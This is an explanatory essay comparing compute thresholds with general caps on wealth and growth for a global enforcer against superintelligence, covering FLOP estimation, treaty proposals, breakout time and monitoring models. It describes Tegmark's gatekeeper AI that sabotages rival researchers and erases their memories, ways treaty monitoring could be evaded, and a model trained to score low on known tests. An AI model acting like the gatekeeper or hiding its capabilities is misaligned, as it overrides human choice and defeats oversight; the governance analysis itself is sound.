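# Capability thresholds as an alternative to general caps on wealth and growth

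## Why a global enforcer might limit its rivals, and the two kinds of limit

Some technologies could let whoever builds them first overthrow every other power on Earth, or could endanger everyone at once. The usual example is superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) far better than people at almost every mental task. A body with the power to stop anyone else from building such a technology would still have to decide what to restrict. It could limit the wealth and growth of everybody who might one day become a danger, or it could forbid a few dangerous steps and leave economies alone. The choice matters even for people with no interest in AI, because the first policy would keep nearly all of them poorer than they could be.

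The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for the most powerful version of such a body. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would all qualify. Even a moral code could count, if its followers favoured one another so reliably that everyone else found it worthwhile to join.

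A body weaker than a singleton might do the same job. States that effectively enforced a treaty against one technology would have no say over anyone's taxes, so they would not meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton. "Global enforcer" is the broader term for any body that enforces a worldwide limit, whether it is a singleton, a coalition of states under a treaty, or an AI with that task.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, but he doesn't assume it will be good. When an ordinary state ruins its economy, other states can overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers a model to copy. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do this. He suggests that a good singleton might partly remedy the problem by maintaining a variety of societies within it. An enforcer that stopped all of those societies from growing would presumably lose much of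 the benefit.

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes an extreme case of a minimal enforcer, which he calls the gatekeeper. It is a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to prevent a second superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. It watches for attempts with the least intrusive surveillance it can devise, and it spreads ideas that favour human self-determination. If some researchers still try to build a rival, it first discourages them, then distracts them, and finally sabotages their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of it. It would not intervene in anything else, even if people caused great suffering or drove themselves extinct.

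The gatekeeper doesn't cap anyone's income, but it has drawbacks. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises its world as one where robots slightly less intelligent than humans abound but technological progress is "forever stymied". Tegmark has the gatekeeper's critics object similarly that spreading life beyond the Solar System may require what it forbids. If the forbidden technology would have been a main source of growth, a narrow ban limits growth too, whatever its purpose. The gatekeeper's aims are minimal, but its surveillance has to reach everywhere that somebody might try to develop the forbidden technology. Tegmark grants it almost unlimited technology for this, which no treaty organisation would have.

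### Why growth alone can look like a threat

An enforcer can worry about its rivals' growth even if it does not think they are hostile. The standard reasoning comes from the study of war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains it with a simple bargaining model in which two sides divide a territory worth 1. If they fight, the challenger wins everything with probability p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the value. The challenger can expect p(1 − d) from a war, so the incumbent can avoid war by conceding that much. The incumbent then keeps 1 − p(1 − d), which is d more than the (1 − p)(1 − d) it could expect from fighting. As long as the balance of power does not change and each side knows the other's strength, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to war.

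Growth changes p, the challenger's chance of winning a war. In an invented example, the whole territory is worth 1 per period, fighting destroys a tenth of that value, and p is 20 per cent now but 70 per cent from the next period on. War today gives the incumbent an expected 0.72 in every period. If the incumbent waits, it can keep the whole territory for now, but from the next period on it has to concede 0.63 and keeps 0.37. Over two periods, war is worth 1.44 to the incumbent and waiting is worth 1.37, and each further period adds 0.35 to the gap. Both sides would do better than by fighting if the challenger settled permanently for a fifth of the territory, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was strong.

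This is the commitment problem of Powell's title. He finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war, in which large, rapid shifts in power lead to fighting because the side gaining power cannot commit now to how it will act later. He lists unequal economic growth as one possible cause of such shifts. He also describes how war can start for a separate reason, when arming forever to deter a rival costs more than the expected cost of removing the threat once.

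A rival's peaceful conduct offers little reassurance. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that in the standard models, a rising state has good reason to keep the peace while its relative power grows, so a peaceful record is equally consistent with a harmless rival and one that is waiting to grow stronger. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to the period before one state builds a superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in that period.

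These models describe states with no authority above them, and a global enforcer is meant to be that authority. But its position lasts only as long as no one outgrows it, so it faces much the same calculation. Unlike Powell's incumbent, it can impose a limit in place of the promise that the rival cannot credibly make. On a charitable view, the limit is an alternative to preventive war. What it should limit depends on what drives p, the rival's chance of winning. If p rises steadily with the rival's total resources, the enforcer has to limit those resources. If p stays near zero until the rival acquires a particular capability and then jumps, blocking that capability may be enough.

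### A general cap or a threshold

A general cap is a limit on wealth, economic growth or total computing capacity, whatever people use these for. A threshold is a fixed, measurable limit that no one may cross, or that triggers legal duties when someone crosses it. A rule that no country may own more than a million AI chips would be a general cap even though it concerns a particular technology, because it would bind a country that used every chip to forecast the weather. A rule that no one may train a single AI model with more than a set amount of computation would be a threshold, and it would let the same country own as many chips as it liked.

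One of Tegmark's possible futures, which Conn lists as "Reversion", is a pure example of the general approach. In it, humanity avoids superintelligence by returning to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. A narrower rule can still come with intrusive enforcement. In the scenario called "1984", an Orwellian surveillance state led by humans bans only certain kinds of AI research.

Advocates of thresholds nevertheless expect the economic cost to be small. Anthony Aguirre, who proposes a worldwide limit on computation in his essay *Keep the Future Human*, writes that with such caps in place "Tool AI would still be an enormous industry", meaning systems that help people without replacing them. His forecast is untested, and it assumes that the limit would continue to separate tools from superintelligence. Advocates of a general cap doubt that it would, because they think a rival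 with enough wealth and chips can exceed any threshold before an enforcer can react.

### How to count training compute

The most commonly proposed AI thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A modern language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. During training, the model tries to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge quantity of text, and the training process adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions.

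Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual way to estimate the total. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, or four. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

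training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a good worked case because the company published the figures, though it is well behind today's strongest systems. According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

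Meta reports the same number and says it is almost fifty times the figure for the largest model in its previous generation, Llama 2.

The formula is rough but works well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares it with a detailed count for the same model. The detailed count, which includes the extra work that long passages of text require, is 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6 per cent. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters are counted. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, still calls the formula "the standard approximation" and applies it to a list of smaller models. Size alone would be a poor basis for regulation, because a small model can be trained on a lot of data. Qwen3-8B, one of the models on the list,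 has about a fiftieth of the parameters of Meta's model, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its total of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP is only about 22 times lower.

Training compute can also be estimated without knowing the model's design, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 operations per second. Erben and colleagues put the usual share at between 20 and 60 per cent. At 40 per cent, that cluster needs about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An enforcer could get most of these inputs from a company that rents out chips, even if that company never sees the model. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler,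 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2023, and at that pace a factor of two amounts to only six months of growth.

### What a threshold measures, and what happens at the line

People fear what a finished model can do, and training compute is only a stand-in for that. Heim and Koessler explain that more training compute goes with lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower loss goes with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each link is imperfect, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

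The first link, from compute to loss, is the best understood. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11 per cent. Particular abilities sometimes appear to jump while loss falls gradually, but the loss curve doesn't show where those jumps happen or where danger begins, so whoever writes the threshold has to choose a point that the curve doesn't mark. The later links depend on factors that a count of operations leaves out, such as who has the model and how well society can defend itself. Erben and colleagues add that the relationship between compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now get better answers by using more computation when they run a trained model.

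A threshold set on a capability itself can be checked only once there is a model to test, whereas compute can be estimated before training starts. A regulator who wants to inspect new models before their release can wait for the finished model, but an enforcer trying to keep a certain model from existing cannot. Tegmark's gatekeeper avoids this problem because it is intelligent enough to recognise an attempt in progress. A treaty organisation with human staff would probably have to rely on a proxy such as compute.

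Thresholds also differ in what happens when a developer crosses them. A ban forbids crossing, while a trigger allows it but imposes duties, such as notifying an authority and assessing the model's risks. The thresholds in European Union and California law are triggers. Aguirre's proposal combines the two. An international agency would set a binding limit on computation, and safety standards would apply above a lower threshold.

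| | Measures the capability | Measures a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Tegmark's gatekeeper: no second superintelligence | *Keep the Future Human*: a binding limit on computation |
| Trigger | Heim and Koessler: tests of a model's abilities decide which safety measures its developer must take | The EU's AI Act: duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP |

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute as a trigger, an "initial filter" that picks out models for capability tests, which then decide what follows. They think that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and less final the demands attached to it should be. A compute ban attaches the most final demand to a very crude measure. But they were writing about regulating companies, where there is usually time to correct a mistake. If crossing a threshold even once could unseat the enforcer or kill everyone, a crude measure that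 works in advance may well be more useful than a precise one that works afterwards.

Existing AI laws mostly use triggers, so they are indirect evidence about how a ban would work. Experience with them can help show whether officials and companies can agree on how to count FLOP, and how long a threshold stays sensible after it becomes law. But a developer that passes 10^25 FLOP in Europe takes on some extra work and keeps its model, so it has only a modest reason to conceal the training run or stay just under the threshold. Under a ban it would lose the model, so it would have a much stronger incentive to hide the run or to get more capability out of the permitted amount of compute.

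## The case that a few forbidden thresholds are enough

People who favour a threshold think that p, the rival's chance of winning, jumps because of one particular step. Their case requires that people can identify the dangerous step in advance, that the step needs an input that is scarce and easy to observe, and that it takes long enough for somebody to stop it.

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, relies on all three in his argument about superintelligence. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he writes that the only known way to make AI both powerful and general is to run enormous computations on neural networks, which are models made up of billions of adjustable numbers. (He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that matches or exceeds the best humans across a wide range of tasks and can act on its own.) So the step to forbid is a very large computation. It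 needs specialised chips, which he compares to enriched uranium because they are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority. Nobody can copy a chip factory and send it across a border for almost nothing, as anyone can with software.

How long the step takes depends on how many chips the rival has. Aguirre would forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100 processors, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, would need almost five years to reach that limit. With 100,000 of the same chips the run would take about ten months, and with a million about one month. This is the rival's breakout time, the time it needs to get from what it is permitted to hold to the forbidden capability. The enforcer is safe as long as it can notice the run and stop it in less than the breakout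 time.

### What a general cap would add

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival owns 100,000 H100s and would need ten months to complete a forbidden run. The enforcer takes two months to notice the run and two more to shut it down, so any attempt fails with six months to spare. Now suppose the enforcer also holds the rival's growth to 1 per cent a year when it would otherwise have been 3 per cent. After fifty years the rival is about 60 per cent poorer than it would have been. If the three premises have held throughout, its attempts would have failed even without the cap, so the cap's large cost added no safety.

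A cap on wealth alone would also be a poor way to stop the run. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in rented chips, using a rental price they call rather optimistic, so 10^27 would cost about $700 million. The world economy produces around $100 trillion a year. An enforcer that relied only on a wealth cap would have to make almost every government on Earth too poor to spend a billion dollars on a single project.

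A cap on total computing capacity is a more serious alternative, because it directly affects breakout time. If the rival in the example grows from 100,000 chips to a million, it can finish the run in a month, before the enforcer has noticed. So the claim that a general cap adds cost but no safety is true only while growth leaves all three premises intact, and growth can undermine them by paying for more chips.

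### Why training compute is the favoured input

Heim and Koessler think training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that need oversight, partly because developers can't easily manipulate it. With a given set of methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, so staying under the limit means giving up some of the capability that caused concern. Test scores are easier to manipulate, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test without reducing its real abilities.

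They accept that better methods reduce the compute a given capability requires, but they treat this as gradual progress by the whole field, not as evasion. That distinction is fair for a regulator, and they recommend checking at least every couple of months whether the American threshold needs to change. It would be less reassuring to a global enforcer, because a rival that reaches the forbidden capability with a permitted amount of compute is just as dangerous whether or not it meant to evade the rule.

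Large training runs are also hard to start by accident. They occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so developers calculate the number of operations beforehand. An article from the Institute for Law and AI, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, points out that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which means many of the records an outside checker would want already exist. Inspecting those records would not expose a model's design, so a government worried about espionage should find inspection easier to accept.

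The cost of training keeps the number of affected developers small, at least for now. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a training run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million, which most universities and small companies won't spend on one model. But they also cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost less than $3 million ten years later. According to the Institute for Law and AI's article, there were only two models above 10^23 operations in 2017, and more than 200 by the time it was written.

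There is less agreement on which compute to count. After the main training run, developers refine a model with further training and with techniques such as better prompting. Heim and Koessler would leave this out, since the extra training usually takes only about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run, and many different companies may refine the same model. The EU's AI Act includes it. Heim and Koessler also report that refinements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so a ban that counted only the main run would need a wide margin.

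None of this is an argument for a ban, and Heim and Koessler, who want compute used only as a first filter, don't present it as one. They approve of the EU letting a company whose model exceeds its threshold try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and so escape the extra duties. The Institute for Law and AI's article also treats a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny "rather than an end in and of itself". Heim and Koessler make an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a few well-resourced companies, where they accept that compute alone may decide the requirements. But their example is a duty on large cloud providers to check who their customers are, not a ban on training models.

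### Two proposals for a ban

In 2023 the campaigner Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted a treaty whose main provision is a worldwide limit on the compute used to develop any AI system. Its members would ban developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP, for military as well as civilian purposes. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and information security rules. The treaty wouldn't limit anyone's wealth or the number of chips a country may own, although governments would have to report the locations of their large concentrations of hardware.

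The limit is very low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the same year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP according to the Institute for Law and AI's article, twenty times the limit. Even Qwen3-8B, which can run on a good laptop, would be illegal at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Since the ban covers possession, a government that applied it literally would have to police laptops that hold such models. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run costs about $700,000 at the treaty's upper threshold and about $700 at the lower one, so the treaty's duties would reach hobbyists. The low thresholds do provide a wide margin of safety, but Heim and Koessler recommend the opposite approach, with stricter demands at higher thresholds.

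The treaty also forbids human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of how much compute they take, so the ban would still apply if somebody found a method that needed less compute. Unlike a numerical limit, however, this ban would require members to agree on what human-level AI is. An annual conference in Geneva would review the compute limit, and a new international agency could lift it if the agency had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. A member that chose to leave openly would have to give six months' notice.

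Aguirre would start with a cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP for training a model, and would also bar any AI system from running at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. He adds the second limit because a cap on training would not stop AI from operating too quickly. Developers would report any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or run at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. In the example in his appendixes, the United States first asks companies to pause runs that might exceed the cap, then negotiates an agreement with China and the other countries that can make advanced chips. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the agreement. It could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could guarantee that their systems were safe.

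When he published this in March 2025, no developer had trained a model with that much compute, but some may have since. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported above 10^26 operations. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about twenty months, so the first runs of 10^27 would have come during 2026 if that pace held. Adopting the same cap now might therefore take existing models away from their users, which is politically much harder than preventing future ones.

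Below the caps, the requirements depend on how many of three properties an AI is strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under the tiers in the appendixes, an AI weak in all three faces no requirements. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence, so its developers would need no permission to train it, though a country might ask for evidence of safety before anyone used it. If a model has two of the properties, its developer must register it before training and have it independently audited before release. If it has all three, the developer needs approval before training starts and is by default liable for any harm, even without proof of carelessness. Aguirre hopes that this will steer companies towards Tool AI, which he thinks could transform medicine, speed up science and improve education.

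He needs the tiers because the caps alone are supposed to stop only a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes in the same chapter that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent AGI that could seriously disrupt society. To address that risk, he relies on liability and licensing, which involve a lot of judgement.

Counting computation is also harder than it looks from the round figure. The method in the appendixes adds up every computation that could have affected a model, including the training of any other model that wrote some of its data. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to train a small model on text generated by one that took 5 × 10^26. The small model's total is then slightly more than 5 × 10^26. This rule stops people from splitting a forbidden run between a series of models that train one another. But the count goes back only to the point where a human made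 a "significant change" to the input, and people with billions of dollars at stake will disagree about what is significant.

Aguirre wants the chips to do much of the checking. Each would carry a secret key for signing messages, and could block connections to chips that are not on an approved list, or stop running when it reaches a licensed number of operations. He thinks only a few large companies would have to cooperate, and most buyers of ordinary computers would notice nothing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes developing superintelligence, has also drafted an international agreement with compute limits.

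### Why a sharp limit may hold better than a graded one

Having a panel of experts judge each model on its merits would lead to fewer silly decisions than applying a fixed number, but the number might be easier to uphold. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) studies tacit bargaining, in which opponents settle on limits when they can't talk freely or don't trust what they hear. Both sides would rather stop somewhere than go on escalating, and each has to guess where the other will stop. They tend to settle on a focal point, an outcome so conspicuous that each expects the other to expect it. If two people have to divide $100 without speaking, and get nothing if their claims add up to more than $100, half each is the obvious choice.

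Schelling's best example is poison gas, which the two sides in the Second World War refrained from using under a largely unspoken agreement. "No gas" is a simpler rule than "some gas", which raises questions about how much, where and against whom. A side that had used a little would have had no way to show where it meant to stop. Schelling makes the same argument about nuclear weapons. A small one may do no more damage than conventional artillery, but the tradition of not using any gives both sides a line to keep to. He expects that line to lose most of its force once somebody has used one.

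Something similar could happen with training runs. If the rule weighs a model's purpose, its safeguards and its owner's reputation, every developer can argue that its own run is fine, and an enforcer that accepts one such argument will find it harder to refuse the next. Schelling describes a negotiator who has been demanding 60 per cent. He can retreat to 50 and hold firm, but if he goes to 49 the other side will assume that he will keep conceding. If an enforcer let one favoured laboratory train at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, other developers would similarly expect it to make more exceptions.

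But the analogy with gas also counts against a FLOP limit. Schelling concludes that tacit limits must be "qualitatively distinguishable from the alternatives", and that a difference of degree is not enough. He thinks a limit on the size of nuclear weapons in the Korean War would have been much harder to sustain than the limit of using none. The equivalent of "no gas" is "no AI", while a cap of 10^27 FLOP is closer to "some gas", since a slightly larger run is the same kind of activity.

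This is less damaging than it sounds, because a treaty is an explicit bargain. The parties can write the number into it, so nobody has to guess. People also sometimes converge on a point on a continuous scale if something makes it stand out. The thirty-eighth parallel became a powerful focus for the stalemate in Korea, although it is only a line of latitude. When governments had to share the costs of a United Nations relief agency in the 1940s, they considered many formulas and settled on 1 per cent of gross national product, which Schelling calls the roundest conceivable number.

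Powers of ten seem to have this kind of attraction for people who write compute thresholds. The EU set its threshold at 10^25, President Biden's 2023 executive order set 10^26 in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and both proposals for a ban use powers of ten throughout. This may only reflect how rough the estimates are. Not every threshold is a power of ten, though. The Institute for Law and AI's article mentions a vetoed California bill with a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for modified models. Preferring powers of ten cuts the options to a few, but people have chosen different ones and still have to negotiate which to use.

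Legal theory offers an argument for sharp limits that doesn't depend on tacit bargaining. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit. Courts decide what a standard requires afterwards, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules usually take more work to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards are usually harder to follow and apply, because each driver has to predict what a judge will think. People are more likely to behave as the law intends if they can easily find out whether a rule covers what they plan to do.

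For a global ban, timing probably matters more than cost. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is a rule that an enforcer can apply before a training run starts. The clause against human-level AI in Miotti's treaty is a standard. As with any capability threshold, an enforcer can't confidently judge whether a system violates it until the system is finished.

Critics usually complain that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. The limit would forbid a weather-forecasting AI trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP but allow a dangerous system trained with 9 × 10^26. Kaplow partly answers this complaint by separating the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can contain exemptions and still have its content fixed in advance, so a treaty could explicitly permit larger weather models. But inspectors, who could previously just count operations, would then have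 to look inside each exempt model to check that it forecasts the weather.

### The objection that any number is arbitrary

To a critic, a compute threshold looks like a guess that an agency would enforce. Nothing special happens to an AI model at 10^27 FLOP. If one developer stops training at 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP and another at 1.01 × 10^27, the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues implies that their models differ in loss by about 0.1 per cent, yet only the second developer has broken the law. The two proposals for a ban set the threshold at 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and this thousandfold difference suggests that nobody knows where the danger begins.

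Defenders of a threshold can reply that a limit can be useful even if its exact position is arbitrary. A speed limit of 95 or 105 kilometres an hour would work about as well as one of 100, but drivers and police need to know which it is, and any of the three is better than leaving everyone to decide for themselves. Schelling offers the question "If not here, where?" as a reply to anyone who wants to move such a line.

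That answer works only if the line is in roughly the right place. Suppose that danger begins somewhere between 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP. Limits of 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would both be safe, and the choice between them would affect only some harmless models. A limit of 10^27 also looks safe, but refinements worth a twentyfold increase in training compute would make a model trained at that limit as capable as one trained with 2 × 10^28, which might already be dangerous. A limit of 10^29 would not prevent the danger even if everyone observed it. The right place for the line can also change. *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that better algorithms may make a lower limit necessary or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant, and Aguirre defends his caps partly as a way to gain time before that happens.

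## The case that wealth and computing capacity must be limited too

A compute threshold forbids training runs above a set size but leaves it legal to accumulate the wealth and computing capacity needed for one. People who want broader limits object that a rival could make nearly all its preparations legally and then cross the threshold before anyone could respond.

Proponents of limiting wealth and computing capacity argue that wealth can buy chips, electricity and researchers. The same chips can forecast the weather or help train a forbidden model, so the more chips a rival legally owns, the shorter its breakout time, meaning the time it would need to build such a model. Once that time is too short for the enforcer to react, the enforcer can't uphold the threshold without limiting the stock of chips in advance. And if a rich rival can build or hide chips faster than inspectors can count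 them, the enforcer has to limit wealth too.

No one seems to have published this argument in full. Several authors defend the steps about chips, but they propose to restrict chips and research or to watch people more closely. The final step, from chips to wealth, is a reconstruction of what an advocate of a general cap would need to claim.

### How a growing stock of chips shortens breakout time

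The invented rival from the earlier example owns 100,000 H100s and needs ten months for a forbidden run, while the enforcer needs four months to notice the run and shut it down. If the rival's stock of chips doubles every six months, its breakout time drops below four months after about eight months. If the stock grew by 3 per cent a year, like an ordinary economy, that would take 31 years. Stocks of AI chips can grow much faster than the economy because governments and companies can move money to them from other uses.

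*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same effect in a treaty between two countries. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so their computing capacity doubles every six months. The weaker country starts six months behind. If it cheats immediately, it needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. Gan contrasts this with the shifts in power that Powell described, because here the visible gap never changes.

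A shorter window makes cheating harder to deter. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months in which a discovery would still be useful. The chance that they miss it for that long is e^(−mw). Gan gives each country an illustrative payoff of 2.5 for complying, 3.2 for cheating successfully, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and an open race begins. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

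3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which works out as mw ≥ 0.383. With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. With a window of 5.7 months it has to be 0.067. Each country gains 1.5 from the treaty compared with a race, and Gan assumes that monitoring costs each of them 27m, so neither will pay for more than 0.056. The monitoring they need passes that level 18.9 months into the pause, and the treaty is no longer worth keeping. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, this happens after 10.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the treaty can last until month 31.8.

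The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. A global enforcer would probably want much more monitoring than the minimum needed to deter a rational country, because at that level a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that rate to 5 per cent would take nearly eight times as much monitoring. But an enforcer with enough power could impose inspections on countries that didn't think them worthwhile. Gan also assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable. In the model, if the leader stayed paused for the full three years and its rival overtook it, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting, so the breakout matters only if a brief lead can do lasting damage.

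Permitted chips could be even more dangerous if a treaty holds back software while hardware keeps growing. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under an agreement called Plan A. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, computing capacity would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times faster. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year could take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and perhaps a single day if it collapsed in 2040.

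Forethought leans towards the opposite policy: stop building chips and chip factories, and let software improve slowly. One reason is that countries can easily add chips later if the policy turns out to be too strict, but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. Forethought admits that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that adding compute may be a safer way to make AI more capable. A ban on new chips is a general cap, so there is a published case for capping computing capacity, though there doesn't seem to be one for capping wealth.

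People who propose thresholds have partly accepted this reasoning. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify compute limits. Two of these also limit processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second. If a speed limit covers training, it guarantees a minimum breakout time. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes almost four months at 10^20 FLOP per second, and more than three years at 10^19. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has special rules for any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

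Barnett (2026), who works at the same institute, describes in *The Closing Window* how such a regime could fail. States that foresee a ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect, and might refuse to let inspectors count chips at military sites. He also points out that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. If inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the world's chips, the missing 1 per cent may be harmless today but enough for a forbidden run once the total is ten times larger. Growth therefore makes the enforcer's job harder even if its inspectors stay just as good. But none of Barnett's remedies limits anyone's wealth. He proposes to track chips, limit the number of chip factories, restrict some AI research and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying it.

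### When the forbidden step becomes cheap

All of this assumes that the forbidden step needs something scarce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what would happen if it didn't. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

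Governments could try to keep the method for building the bomb secret, but other physicists would rediscover it. Governments could also ban the ingredients, but a civilisation can hardly do without metal, and even if the police confiscated every window, broken glass would remain available for a long time. In the worst version of the story, society breaks down until nobody has the means to build a bomb, which is in effect a general cap on wealth that nobody chose.

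Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments became far better at policing individuals and at cooperating with one another. How easy the technology has to be to use depends on how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

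Falling costs are a serious problem for a threshold, since Aguirre's comparison of chips with enriched uranium works only while chips are scarce and training runs need a lot of them. But Bostrom doesn't conclude that the world should stop growing. He thinks that halting technology in general is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing down a few especially dangerous technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium. For the rest he looks to surveillance and global governance, without deciding whether their benefits outweigh their dangers. He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth with wearable cameras, at $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. By contrast, he counts any event at least as bad as a halving of world output for more than a decade as a devastation of civilisation, and a strict enough cap on wealth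 would meet that definition.

Cheap technology is also a problem for a general cap. If anyone can build a forbidden technology from glass and batteries, a wealth cap works only if it leaves people too poor to buy those materials. A wealth cap is most useful when the forbidden technology is expensive to build, which is also when a capability threshold works best.

### How much difference growth makes

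A simple model shows how long a wealth cap could delay a forbidden project. Suppose an actor has wealth W and can divert a share s of it to the project. The actor can cross the threshold once sW is at least C, the cost of the training run that would produce the forbidden capability. The model leaves out the time the run itself would take.

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same capability needs a third as much compute. If computation per dollar also rises 1.37-fold a year, the cost of the run falls by a factor of 3 × 1.37, or about 4.1, every year, while the actor's wealth grows by an assumed 3 per cent. These rates are illustrative. The rise in computation per dollar is close to the doubling every 2.1 years in the estimate that Heim and Koessler cite. Tripling is a cautious choice for efficiency, since the estimates that Barnett cites range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

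If the run initially costs R times what the actor can divert, and wealth grows at a rate g, the waiting time in years is

T = ln R ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.37 + ln(1 + g))

The three terms in the denominator are 1.10 for efficiency, 0.31 for cheaper computation and 0.03 for growth. If R is 1,000, the actor can afford the run after 4.79 years, or after 4.89 years if the enforcer freezes growth altogether. The freeze adds about five weeks, or 2 per cent, and the percentage is the same for any R. If growth were 30 per cent a year, a freeze would add about nine months, or 19 per cent.

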